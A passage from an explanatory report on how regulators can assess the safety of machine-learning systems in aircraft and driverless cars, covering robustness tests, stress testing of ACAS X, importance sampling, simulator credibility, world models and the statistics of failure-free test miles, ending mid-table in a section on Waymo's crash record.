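The first task was to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The dent detector fell well short of this even on unaltered photographs. Its average precision, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections, was 54% for one class of dent and 69% for the other. The team then blurred, brightened or added noise to 522 photographs at increasing intensities. Motion blur and brightening ruined detection of both classes. Under ordinary blur, the detector failed on one class at most intensities, and its score for the other dropped sharply before leveling off at about 30%.

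The team also applied formal analysis to 48 photographs containing 105 marked objects, of which the detector had classified 61 correctly. The analysis proved that the detector's classification of every object, right or wrong, would stay the same when each pixel in and around the object could change by one brightness step. The detector therefore had a perfect stability score, although it was right only 58% of the time. Each analysis took about 30 minutes, and for larger changes the calculated bounds were too loose to be useful.

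The second task was to transcribe air traffic control speech with no more than 10% of words wrong. Two speech recognizers did fairly well until the team shortened the recordings by about a quarter, which makes the speech sound faster. Changing the speakers' accents reduced accuracy much more. One recognizer, trained on recordings from French airports, had word error rates of 88% to 91% for German, Swiss German and Swiss French speakers, without any added disturbance.

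For the third task, the team used the verifier nnenum to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found counterexamples to three. EASA's MLEAP report treats this as a successful analysis of closed-loop reachability, although each property covers only one step.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues compare three approaches in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary. Statistical methods measure performance on a data set, formal methods prove properties, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgment. The table gives their main assessments, which they made before the experiments.

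| Task | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Robustness in corner cases | Suitable | Useful alongside statistical methods | Useful for specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Reachability | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
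| Use on large problems | Possible by sampling | Possible for small regions | Needs people |

The experiments showed that a suitable method may still require too much computing power to use. Testing the stability of a learning algorithm means retraining the model repeatedly, but the project's graphics processors did not have enough memory to train the large speech recognizers even once. The team estimated that a single training run on the server's ordinary processors would take 2,000 days. An authority that wanted to repeat this test would need computing facilities similar to the applicant's.

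### Generalisation bounds in practice

MLEAP also calculated the generalisation bounds that EASA asks applicants to provide. The table gives the range of results from four published formulas, applied before and after training.

| Function | Adjustable numbers in the model | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Dent detection | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
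| Speech recognition | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |

Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 15 on the difference is useless. The project concluded that the bounds can be informative for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. It estimated that a tight bound for a deep network would take more than a billion training examples.

When the team retrained one of the ACAS Xu networks and tried nine formulas, five still gave values above 1. An applicant could therefore make the evidence look better by reporting only the formulas that worked. The bounds concern the average error in the penalties that the network predicts for each instruction. Even a tiny error can make the network choose the wrong instruction when two have nearly equal penalties.

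### Why a robustness score is not a failure rate

Accuracy under attack measures how often a detector is correct after a program has made the most harmful change it could find to each photograph. Ordinary weather does not produce changes selected for harm, so a score of 57% does not mean that the detector will fail in 43% of encounters with pedestrians. Scores under natural corruption are closer to real use, but they do not account for how often each condition occurs.

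Suppose detector A misses a pedestrian in 0.001 of encounters in clear weather and 0.04 in fog. To find the failure rate in use, an engineer weights each rate by the share of encounters in that condition. If 5% of encounters are in fog, the failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00295. The plain average, 0.0205, would be right only if half of all encounters were in fog. The weighting can change the choice between detector A and a detector B that does better in fog and worse in clear weather.

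| | Clear | Fog | Plain average | In use, 5% fog | In use, 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.0205 | 0.00295 | 0.0127 |
| Detector B | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.00575 | 0.0095 |

Detector B has the better plain average, but in a city with 5% fog it misses almost twice as many pedestrians as A. B is safer only when fog accounts for more than about 17% of encounters. A regulator who relied on the robustness score alone could therefore approve the more dangerous detector.

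The weights come from the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of situation occurring in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains that autonomous vehicles need these probabilities within the operational design domain, not just a list of possible scenarios. It illustrates the effect of the profile with a language model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the model's estimated reliability.

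The profile is itself uncertain, especially for a new service. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives each situation a range of probabilities instead of a single value. If a log contains M encounters, of which m were in fog, the estimated share of encounters in fog runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s). The number s sets the weight of the assessor's prior assumptions, and 2 is a common choice. With s = 2 and 1 foggy encounter out of 20, the share lies between 4.5% and 13.6%, and detector A's failure rate between 0.0028 and 0.0063. With 10 out of 200, the failure rate lies between 0.0029 and 0.0033. The method assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the log, so these ranges don't account for the company moving its taxis to a foggier city.

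An applicant can make such changes easier to handle by reporting a separate failure rate for each condition, as in the safety case that *CUBICS* (2026) proposes. Its test example divides operation into eight situations, based on whether it is raining, the wind is high, and it is day or night. An authority could then recalculate the overall rate for a new city without new tests, if the rate within each situation stays roughly constant.

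### Reliability models built on local robustness

Weather categories are broad, and a detector may fail on particular images within them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same weighting to much smaller regions. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the probability that the classifier is wrong in each one, and multiply it by the probability that a real input falls there. Adding the results gives the probability of a wrong answer on the next input:

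λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λᵢ is the error probability in cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability of an input from that cell. To estimate λᵢ, the researchers sample random points in the cell and count the wrong answers. A verifier could help by proving that the classifier is right throughout a cell, which would show that λᵢ is zero. Proving only that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the cell would not be enough, because that answer could be wrong.

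The model depends on six assumptions:

- Errors in the estimates for different cells, and for their probabilities, are independent.
- Inputs with different correct answers are always at least some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance.
- The data follow the operational profile.
- Every input in a sufficiently small cell has the same correct answer.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
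- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

The third assumption often fails because developers deliberately collect extra examples of rare situations. The researchers suggest estimating the profile from separate, unlabeled data instead. The fifth matters because many cells contain no labeled example, and the program treats the classifier's most common answer in those cells as correct. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the program records it as perfect there.

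Zhao and colleagues first tried the model on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes, which they compare to red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated an error probability of 0.49%, while the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8%. Both figures would estimate the same quantity if the test points followed the operational profile, so an authority should ask why the test error is almost four times as high. They attribute the lower figure to the classifier's robustness, but the rule for unlabeled cells could also hide errors.

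Their upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence also needs checking, because it matches their formula only if the numbers they list as variances are really standard deviations. If the numbers are variances, the limit is about 0.88%.

Images have too many numbers to divide into cells this way, so the researchers used another network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most probable cells. For small color photographs, they estimated an error probability of 23%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. The calculation covered 23,000 cells at nearly seven seconds each, or about 43 hours in total, and gave no confidence limit. The 23% estimate includes errors on random variations around real photographs, so it describes reliability in use only if cameras produce such variations.

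Robustness results can also serve as background evidence when an assessor statistically evaluates a system's operating record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a conservative method for classifiers in vehicles. The assessor states which claims about the rates of false alarms and misses the earlier evidence supports, then calculates the least favorable conclusion consistent with both that evidence and the operating record. The method assumes a stable operational profile and independent inputs, but successive camera frames are not independent.

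### Whether small changes matter for safety

Researchers disagree about whether tests with small pixel changes are relevant to safety. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that developers who ignore the operational profile are likely to waste their testing budget on examples that are unrealistic or very rare. They propose searching instead for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use.

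The MLEAP results support the view that a good score for small changes does not guarantee a good score for large natural ones. The dent detector withstood every one-step pixel change in the formal analysis but failed under blur, and the speech recognizer failed on different accents. This evidence is limited because the formal analysis covered only 48 photographs, the blur was artificial, and the project used more than one version of the detector.

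The main counterargument concerns deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure, so its rarity in normal traffic offers little reassurance. Researchers have made image classifiers misread stop signs by putting stickers on them. But a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. One that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each color value by 100 steps produces a distance of about 13.6, more than ten times the radius in the smoothing example. An applicant worried about stickers should test or certify the detector against changes of that shape and size, because a certificate for small changes spread over the image would not cover them.

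Small changes are more clearly relevant when the inputs are measurements. In ACAS Xu, a change of two degrees in bearing can represent a real sensor error, and an engineer can set the limit on the change from the sensor's specification. Even for images, robustness results can help developers find weak spots. In MLEAP's formal analysis, the detector's output varied about a hundred times more for objects detected with low confidence than for those detected with high confidence. Engineers could use such results to decide which images to examine first.

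For cameras, an authority can ask applicants to express corruption in physical units, such as visibility in meters instead of a fog setting from 0 to 9. Weather records could then show how often each level of visibility occurs where the vehicle will operate.

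## Searching for failures in simulation

Robustness scores describe how a model responds to altered inputs, usually one at a time, but an accident often takes many steps to develop. To see which errors lead to harm, engineers run the whole closed loop in a simulator. They may have any of three aims:

- Find any failure, which gives developers something to investigate.
- Find the most likely failure, which shows where the system needs the least bad luck to go wrong.
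- Estimate the probability of failure, which an authority can compare with a safety target.

A search for any failure at all can produce useless results. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, causing a collision that nobody could avoid. A collision that needs only a wet road and a driver who brakes late deserves more attention because it is more likely. But an authority cannot infer how often a driverless taxi will crash from even the most likely collision, because thousands of less likely ones may add up to a larger risk.

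### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to sample situations at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real use, and count the failures. If the system fails with probability p in each run, n runs produce about np failures, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 failures.

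If the taxi fails in one drive in a million, the engineers need about 100 million simulated drives. At one second of computing per drive, this would take one computer more than three years, or a thousand computers about 28 hours. If the taxi fails in one drive in a billion, the simulations would take a thousand times as long. The computers would spend almost all of that time on drives in which nothing goes wrong, so faster methods make dangerous situations more common in the simulation.

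### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Engineers supply a simulator, a definition of failure and a list of disturbances, which are uncertain events outside the system's control, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's turns. They also supply the probability of each disturbance. A search program then repeats these steps:

1. It puts the simulator in a fixed starting situation.
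2. It chooses a disturbance, and the simulator moves forward one step, with the system under test responding as it normally would.
3. It continues until a failure occurs or time runs out.
4. It scores the whole sequence and uses the score to choose better disturbances next time.

Mathematically, the program tries to maximize

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

over all sequences that end in failure. Here p(x₀ | s₀) is the probability of disturbance x₀ in situation s₀, and so on for each step.

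The score sums the logarithms of these probabilities, which ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would. Suppose two sequences both end in a collision. One needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, so its probability is 0.01 and its score is −4.6. The other needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.001, so its probability is 0.0005 and its score is −7.6. The search ranks the first sequence higher because it is 20 times as likely.

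At the end of a run, the program adds a large bonus to the run's score if a failure occurred. Otherwise it subtracts the miss distance, such as the shortest distance between two aircraft, so a pass at 600 feet scores better than one at 6,000 feet. If the bonus is too small, the program will end up choosing an uneventful flight, which scores well because nothing unlikely happens in it.

Lee and colleagues chose the disturbances with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs. The program records the choices it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch, it favors choices with high average scores, and it adds a bonus to the scores of those it has seldom tried. When it reaches a point it has not visited, it finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages along the route. The method would converge on the best sequence with unlimited runs, but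 it may miss that sequence with only a few thousand.

The search program can work without access to the internals of the system under test or the simulator. A simulator generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. The search program can therefore choose seeds instead of disturbances and learn which lists of seeds lead to failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends this for ACAS X because its simulator combines sensor, aircraft and pilot models that would be complicated to control one by one. An authority could use the same approach on a product whose maker will not disclose its code or network weights.

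### Stress testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues helped validate ACAS X while the FAA was developing it. The FAA gave them prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version for large piloted aircraft, as compiled programs they could run but not inspect. The search would work the same way on a neural network, although ACAS Xa is not one.

For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers drew starting positions from a statistical model based on radar records of US air traffic. They favored positions likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every instruction exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and usually three for later ones. For each starting position, the program ran 2,000 simulations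 of up to 50 seconds each.

The researchers also searched for encounters in which one system failed and another did not. They ran ACAS X and the older TCAS II in parallel simulators with the same seeds, and scored a sequence highly when the aircraft nearly collided under one system but stayed far apart under the other.

| Search | Starting positions | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | Near collisions from 18 of them |
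| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | Near collisions from 25 of them |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 sequences, from 10 starting positions |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 sequences, from 22 starting positions |

The 18% in the first row is not a failure rate, because the researchers started the aircraft close to trouble and the program then chose the pilots' maneuvers. The other 82 starting positions are not necessarily safe, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether they had no possible near collision or the program had failed to find one. Random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time.

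In one typical case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. The pilot then climbed toward the other aircraft from below. Other near collisions happened only when a pilot flew against the instruction before obeying it, or accelerated suddenly toward an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues think such sudden maneuvers are even rarer than their model predicts, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it gives instructions, and the simulator left those warnings out.

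The search with three aircraft exposed a weakness in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to hold the same vertical rate while they converged. The developers already knew about this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

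Lee and colleagues reported their results to the development team, which used them to guide the design and assess the remaining risk. A near collision does not always justify changing the design. ACAS X tends to give instructions later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Making it act earlier would prevent some near collisions but bring back some unnecessary alerts.

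Designers and authorities need probabilities to judge that trade-off. Lee and colleagues cite separate MIT Lincoln Laboratory studies that simulated up to 75 million encounters. In these studies, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters, and produced 52% fewer alerts. In September 2018 RTCA, the US standards body for avionics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

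### Estimating a probability with importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure from simulations in which engineers have deliberately made dangerous situations common. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, which corrects for how often the simulator produces it:

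estimated probability of failure = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed

Suppose a child runs into the road in 0.1% of real drives, and the taxi hits the child in 0.1% of those cases, or one drive in a million. The engineers make the child appear in half of the simulated drives, so they count each collision as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision. In 200,000 drives they expect 100 collisions, which gives an estimated collision rate of 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million. Random simulation would need 500 times as many runs to reach the same accuracy.

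A poor choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the taxi also misreads temporary traffic lights. It meets them in 1% of real drives and crashes in 0.1% of those, so the lights cause ten times as many crashes as the children do. The engineers have not thought of this, and temporary lights appear in only one in 100,000 of their simulated drives. A run of 200,000 drives would include about two such lights, and almost certainly no crash at either. The engineers' estimate would stay near one in a million, with a calculated error of about 10%, although the true figure is 11 in a million.

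About once in 500 such studies, the engineers would see a crash at a temporary light. That crash would get a weight of 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000 and raise the estimate to about one in 200. The estimates are correct on average over many studies, but an authority normally sees only one study. If temporary lights never appear in the simulator, the estimates are wrong even on average. A few very large weights are a warning sign, but their absence does not show that the estimate is reliable, because most studies like this one would contain none.

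Drawing half of the runs with real-world probabilities reduces the danger, since no failure can then count as more than 2. In 200,000 drives the taxi would meet about 1,000 temporary lights, and the engineers would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one crash there. One crash is too few to measure the crash rate, but it would alert them to the problem. This does not correct errors in p, which comes from the operational profile.

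In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find a good sampling distribution q for road traffic. The program controls the surrounding vehicles and learns when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Most moments of a drive have no bearing on a crash, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. During testing, the other vehicles drive normally most of the time, and the researchers weight the results to correct for the extra dangerous maneuvers.

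Feng and colleagues tested an automated vehicle on real tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Later work, such as *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment to the vehicle, because an environment that exposes one vehicle's weaknesses may not expose another's.

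### What an authority can conclude from a search

A failure found in simulation is relatively easy to check, because an assessor with the list of seeds can replay it exactly, and can replay it again after the developers change the system. The assessor also needs to ask whether the failure could happen in reality. In one simulated ACAS X near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the aircraft could ever have reached their starting positions.

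Finding no failures is much less informative than finding one. The search may have been too short, the disturbances may have been too mild, or the simulator may have left out a condition that causes failures. A regulator can interpret the result only if it knows how much of the operational design domain the tests covered.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes UN Regulation 185 as requiring applicants for automated driving approval to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". ODD stands for operational design domain. Scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. Assessors check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Applicants can measure coverage both by the scenarios used in the tests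 and by the driving skills the vehicle showed.

The text that Foretellix quotes includes real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes beyond that text when it claims that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The text also leaves the applicant to propose the coverage target, so the authority has to judge whether the target is high enough.

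High coverage is easy to claim if the categories are broad. Suppose an applicant divides the taxi's domain into 6 kinds of weather, 4 levels of light, 10 speeds, 8 types of road and 12 maneuvers by other road users. This gives 23,040 combinations, and one simulated drive in each would count as 100% coverage. But distances and timings can vary widely within each combination, and a single drive tests only one set of them.

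Testers often fill such gaps by assuming that a vehicle that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this does not generally hold for automated driving. A taxi might brake in time when a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead, but at 25 meters steer around the pedestrian instead and misjudge the gap. The paper also rejects the assumption that if a vehicle completes a maneuver from one starting point, it would also complete it when started from any point along the way.

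An assessor can therefore learn a good deal by changing the applicant's scenarios slightly. Under draft UN guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may ask for more tests and vary the starting conditions, value ranges or assumptions about the environment to check that the applicant's evidence is representative. If the applicant has tested the taxi at 20, 30 and 40 km/h, an assessor could try 33. The changes have to stay within what the simulator can handle.

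### Assessing the simulator

A simulator needs evidence that it is accurate, because an error in it can hide a real failure or create a false one. Regulators call this evidence "credibility". UN News (2026) reports that the new UN driving rules require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria", but the rules set no minimum accuracy.

Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft required manufacturers to state what each simulation tool is for, what it assumes, where its results are uncertain and how large its numerical errors are. Manufacturers also had to compare simulated results with real ones and explain any differences. The quality of the simulation had to be proportionate to the risk. London works for the simulator maker rFpro, which benefits from stricter demands on simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal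 to amend the draft global regulation included a new paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

A single limit on simulator error would not suit every test. Suppose the taxi has to stop within 20 meters on a wet road. The simulator predicts 18 meters, but stops on a test track average 19.5. This error of 1.5 meters would hardly matter if the taxi had 40 meters to stop, but here it uses up most of the 2-meter margin the simulator predicted.

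Each part of a simulator also needs its own checks. London divides the parts into the environment, such as weather and light; the scene, such as vehicles and how their surfaces reflect light; and the sensors. For each part, rFpro documents its tests, the range of conditions in which the results are valid, and the known limitations. Outside that range, a simulated failure may come from an error in the simulator. Failure searches are particularly likely to leave the range because they look for extreme conditions, and few real measurements exist for those.

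Car makers have begun to publish such comparisons. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) is a case study of a simulator that Volvo Cars uses to develop and verify safety functions. It discusses an earlier validation that used a different test setup and left out sideways motion because the setup could not steer fully. An authority could rely on that validation for braking, but not for swerving around a pedestrian.

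The University of York advises that a manufacturer must validate its simulation before using the results to justify less road testing. It adds that simulation suits known causes of failure better than unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. If a simulator omits reflections from wet tram rails, engineers cannot use it to discover that those reflections confuse the taxi's cameras, however many drives they simulate.

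Regulators are still working out how to assess credibility. The UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, already include an annex of principles for it, and guidance from the European Commission's research center, the JRC, covers it in a technical appendix. In October 2026 the Commission presented a list of provisions on credibility and testing that need more work in the automated driving rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain also pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

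### Simulators learned from data

Developers increasingly test driving software inside a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next camera images. The driving software chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the software responds to them. *ZYT-World* (2026) argues that road tests are expensive and capture few rare events, and that tests on fixed recordings cannot show how errors build up as the vehicle moves. Its model generates images for seven cameras, one frame at a time. It takes the car's movement as input, so another program must first calculate how the car responds to the brakes and steering.

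World models can re-create failures that happened on the road. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a test begins with a recording from shortly before the failure, so the software has time to detect the danger and react. Engineers then check whether the failure happens again and whether a new version of the software avoids it. The developers also used the model for training, and their road testers noticed improvements, but the paper describes these only qualitatively.

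*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that driving software was safer in simulated tests of 1,000 scenes after training in a world model. The test scenes were not used in training, but simulated results do not establish that the software is safer on the road. In some robotics research, another AI model decides whether a run succeeded. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one example, WorldGym, which scores runs using a model that interprets images and text, so engineers have to validate that model as well.

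Engineers build a conventional simulator from equations they can check one by one, whereas a world model learns its rules from training data that mostly show ordinary human driving. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that a world model's predictions are unreliable for actions that are rare in those data. Failure searches depend on such actions, including emergency swerves.

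They propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

- L0: The generated video looks realistic.
- L1: The simulated world responds to the vehicle's actions.
- L2: The responses are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the model detects and refuses inputs outside those conditions.
- L3: Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the world model or from the driving software.
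- L4: Within the stated conditions, results in the model predict results on the road.

A successful simulated test would count as evidence of safety only at L4. Oefinger and colleagues applied parts of the first three levels to two public driving models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model commands such as "curve left" for 400 recorded scenes and used a separate program to work out how the vehicle moved in the generated video. That program's average error on real video was 0.77 meters.

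| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, on a standard scale (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Videos that showed the commanded maneuver | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos that ended within 3 m of the right place | 8% | 28% |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked more realistic, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. An authority should therefore give little weight to how convincing a simulation looks. Even Epona stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for only 3.2 seconds, or about 44 meters of travel for a taxi at 50 km/h. Both models responded poorly to commands to start and stop, which is a serious weakness in a tool for testing emergency braking.

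Neither model has reached L4. L2 requires a way to detect inputs outside a world model's valid range, and Oefinger and colleagues state that nobody yet has a general method for this. They cite WorldGym as showing that robot control software can rank the same in a world model as in reality. A ranking can help a developer choose between two versions, but an authority also needs to know how often the chosen version fails. Until a driving model passes such tests, its most defensible use is to suggest scenarios that engineers then re-create on a test track.

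## What test miles and service records can prove

Tests on real roads and in real aircraft don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But the worst failures are so rare that a system can operate for years without one and still be too dangerous to approve. A regulator has to work out how long a clean record needs to be before drawing conclusions from it.

### How long a test without failures must last

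Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of every other hour. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−np) when p is small. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system this bad would pass only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 3.0, or

n ≈ 3/p.

The table applies this formula to the aviation targets, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

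| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Testing can therefore support a claim about a level C function, the highest level that the draft joint standard covers, but not about a level A function. A confidence of 95% means that a system failing at rate p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

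In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The required distance grows as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million.

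If one death occurs during the test, np has to reach 4.74 instead of 3.0, and the distance at the 2025 rate becomes 431 million miles. Proving that automated cars are better than human drivers takes many more miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the RAND figure for a death rate 20% lower as about 5 billion miles. Over that distance there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the lower rate, roughly the smallest difference that chance cannot easily explain.

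### The limits argument of 1993

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can demonstrate extreme reliability by testing alone. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London argued the same in a separate paper that year.

Littlewood and Strigini considered how much an assessor can predict from a good record. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only about one half. A claim about the next billion hours would have to rest almost entirely on something other than the test.

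Butler and Finelli argued that running two separately written programs side by side does not avoid the problem. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But to confirm that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which again takes billions of hours. The same objection applies to two neural networks, especially if engineers trained them on the same images.

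### Adding earlier evidence to the test

An authority usually has evidence besides the test, such as a proof about part of the system or the results of a failure search. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results. Few people can justify all of these probabilities, and when the test produces few failures or none, the unjustified ones can determine the answer.

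In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to make statements that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate." Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion. If the test has no failures, that prior places 90% of the probability exactly at the goal of a hundredth of the human rate. It places the other 10% just above the rate the applicant has to rule out, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect by testing.

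Imagine 1,000 car designs, of which 900 meet the goal and 100 are slightly worse than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose each design drives 69 million miles. About 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones would finish without a death, so 95% of the designs with no deaths would be good. An applicant with this prior needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

In general, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

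n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the goal, p is the rate the applicant must rule out, and 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
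| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Raising the prior from 80% to 95% removes the need for 144 million miles of driving, so an authority should examine the reasons for the prior at least as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Hardly any such history exists for trained networks. A proof about a simple emergency-stop system that uses no machine learning could justify a fairly high prior, but a proof that a pedestrian detector withstands tiny pixel changes could not, because it has little bearing on deaths per mile. A failure search that found nothing should count only to the extent that it covered the conditions in which people die.

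With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favorable assumption is now that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it. The one-in-a-billion aviation target remains impractical to demonstrate even with a good prior. With 90% confidence in a goal 100 times stricter, the applicant would still need about 750 million flight hours.

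### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest published safety record. In 2021, *Certified Control* contrasted the 20 million miles Waymo then claimed with the 275 million in the RAND calculation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. About a third of those miles were in Phoenix and most of the rest were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta.

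| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

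Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in graphs, but they can be estimated from its figures, which imply 3 serious crashes where average drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is exact, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction. For crashes causing any injury, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the interval is 79% to 85%.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
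|---|---|---|---|
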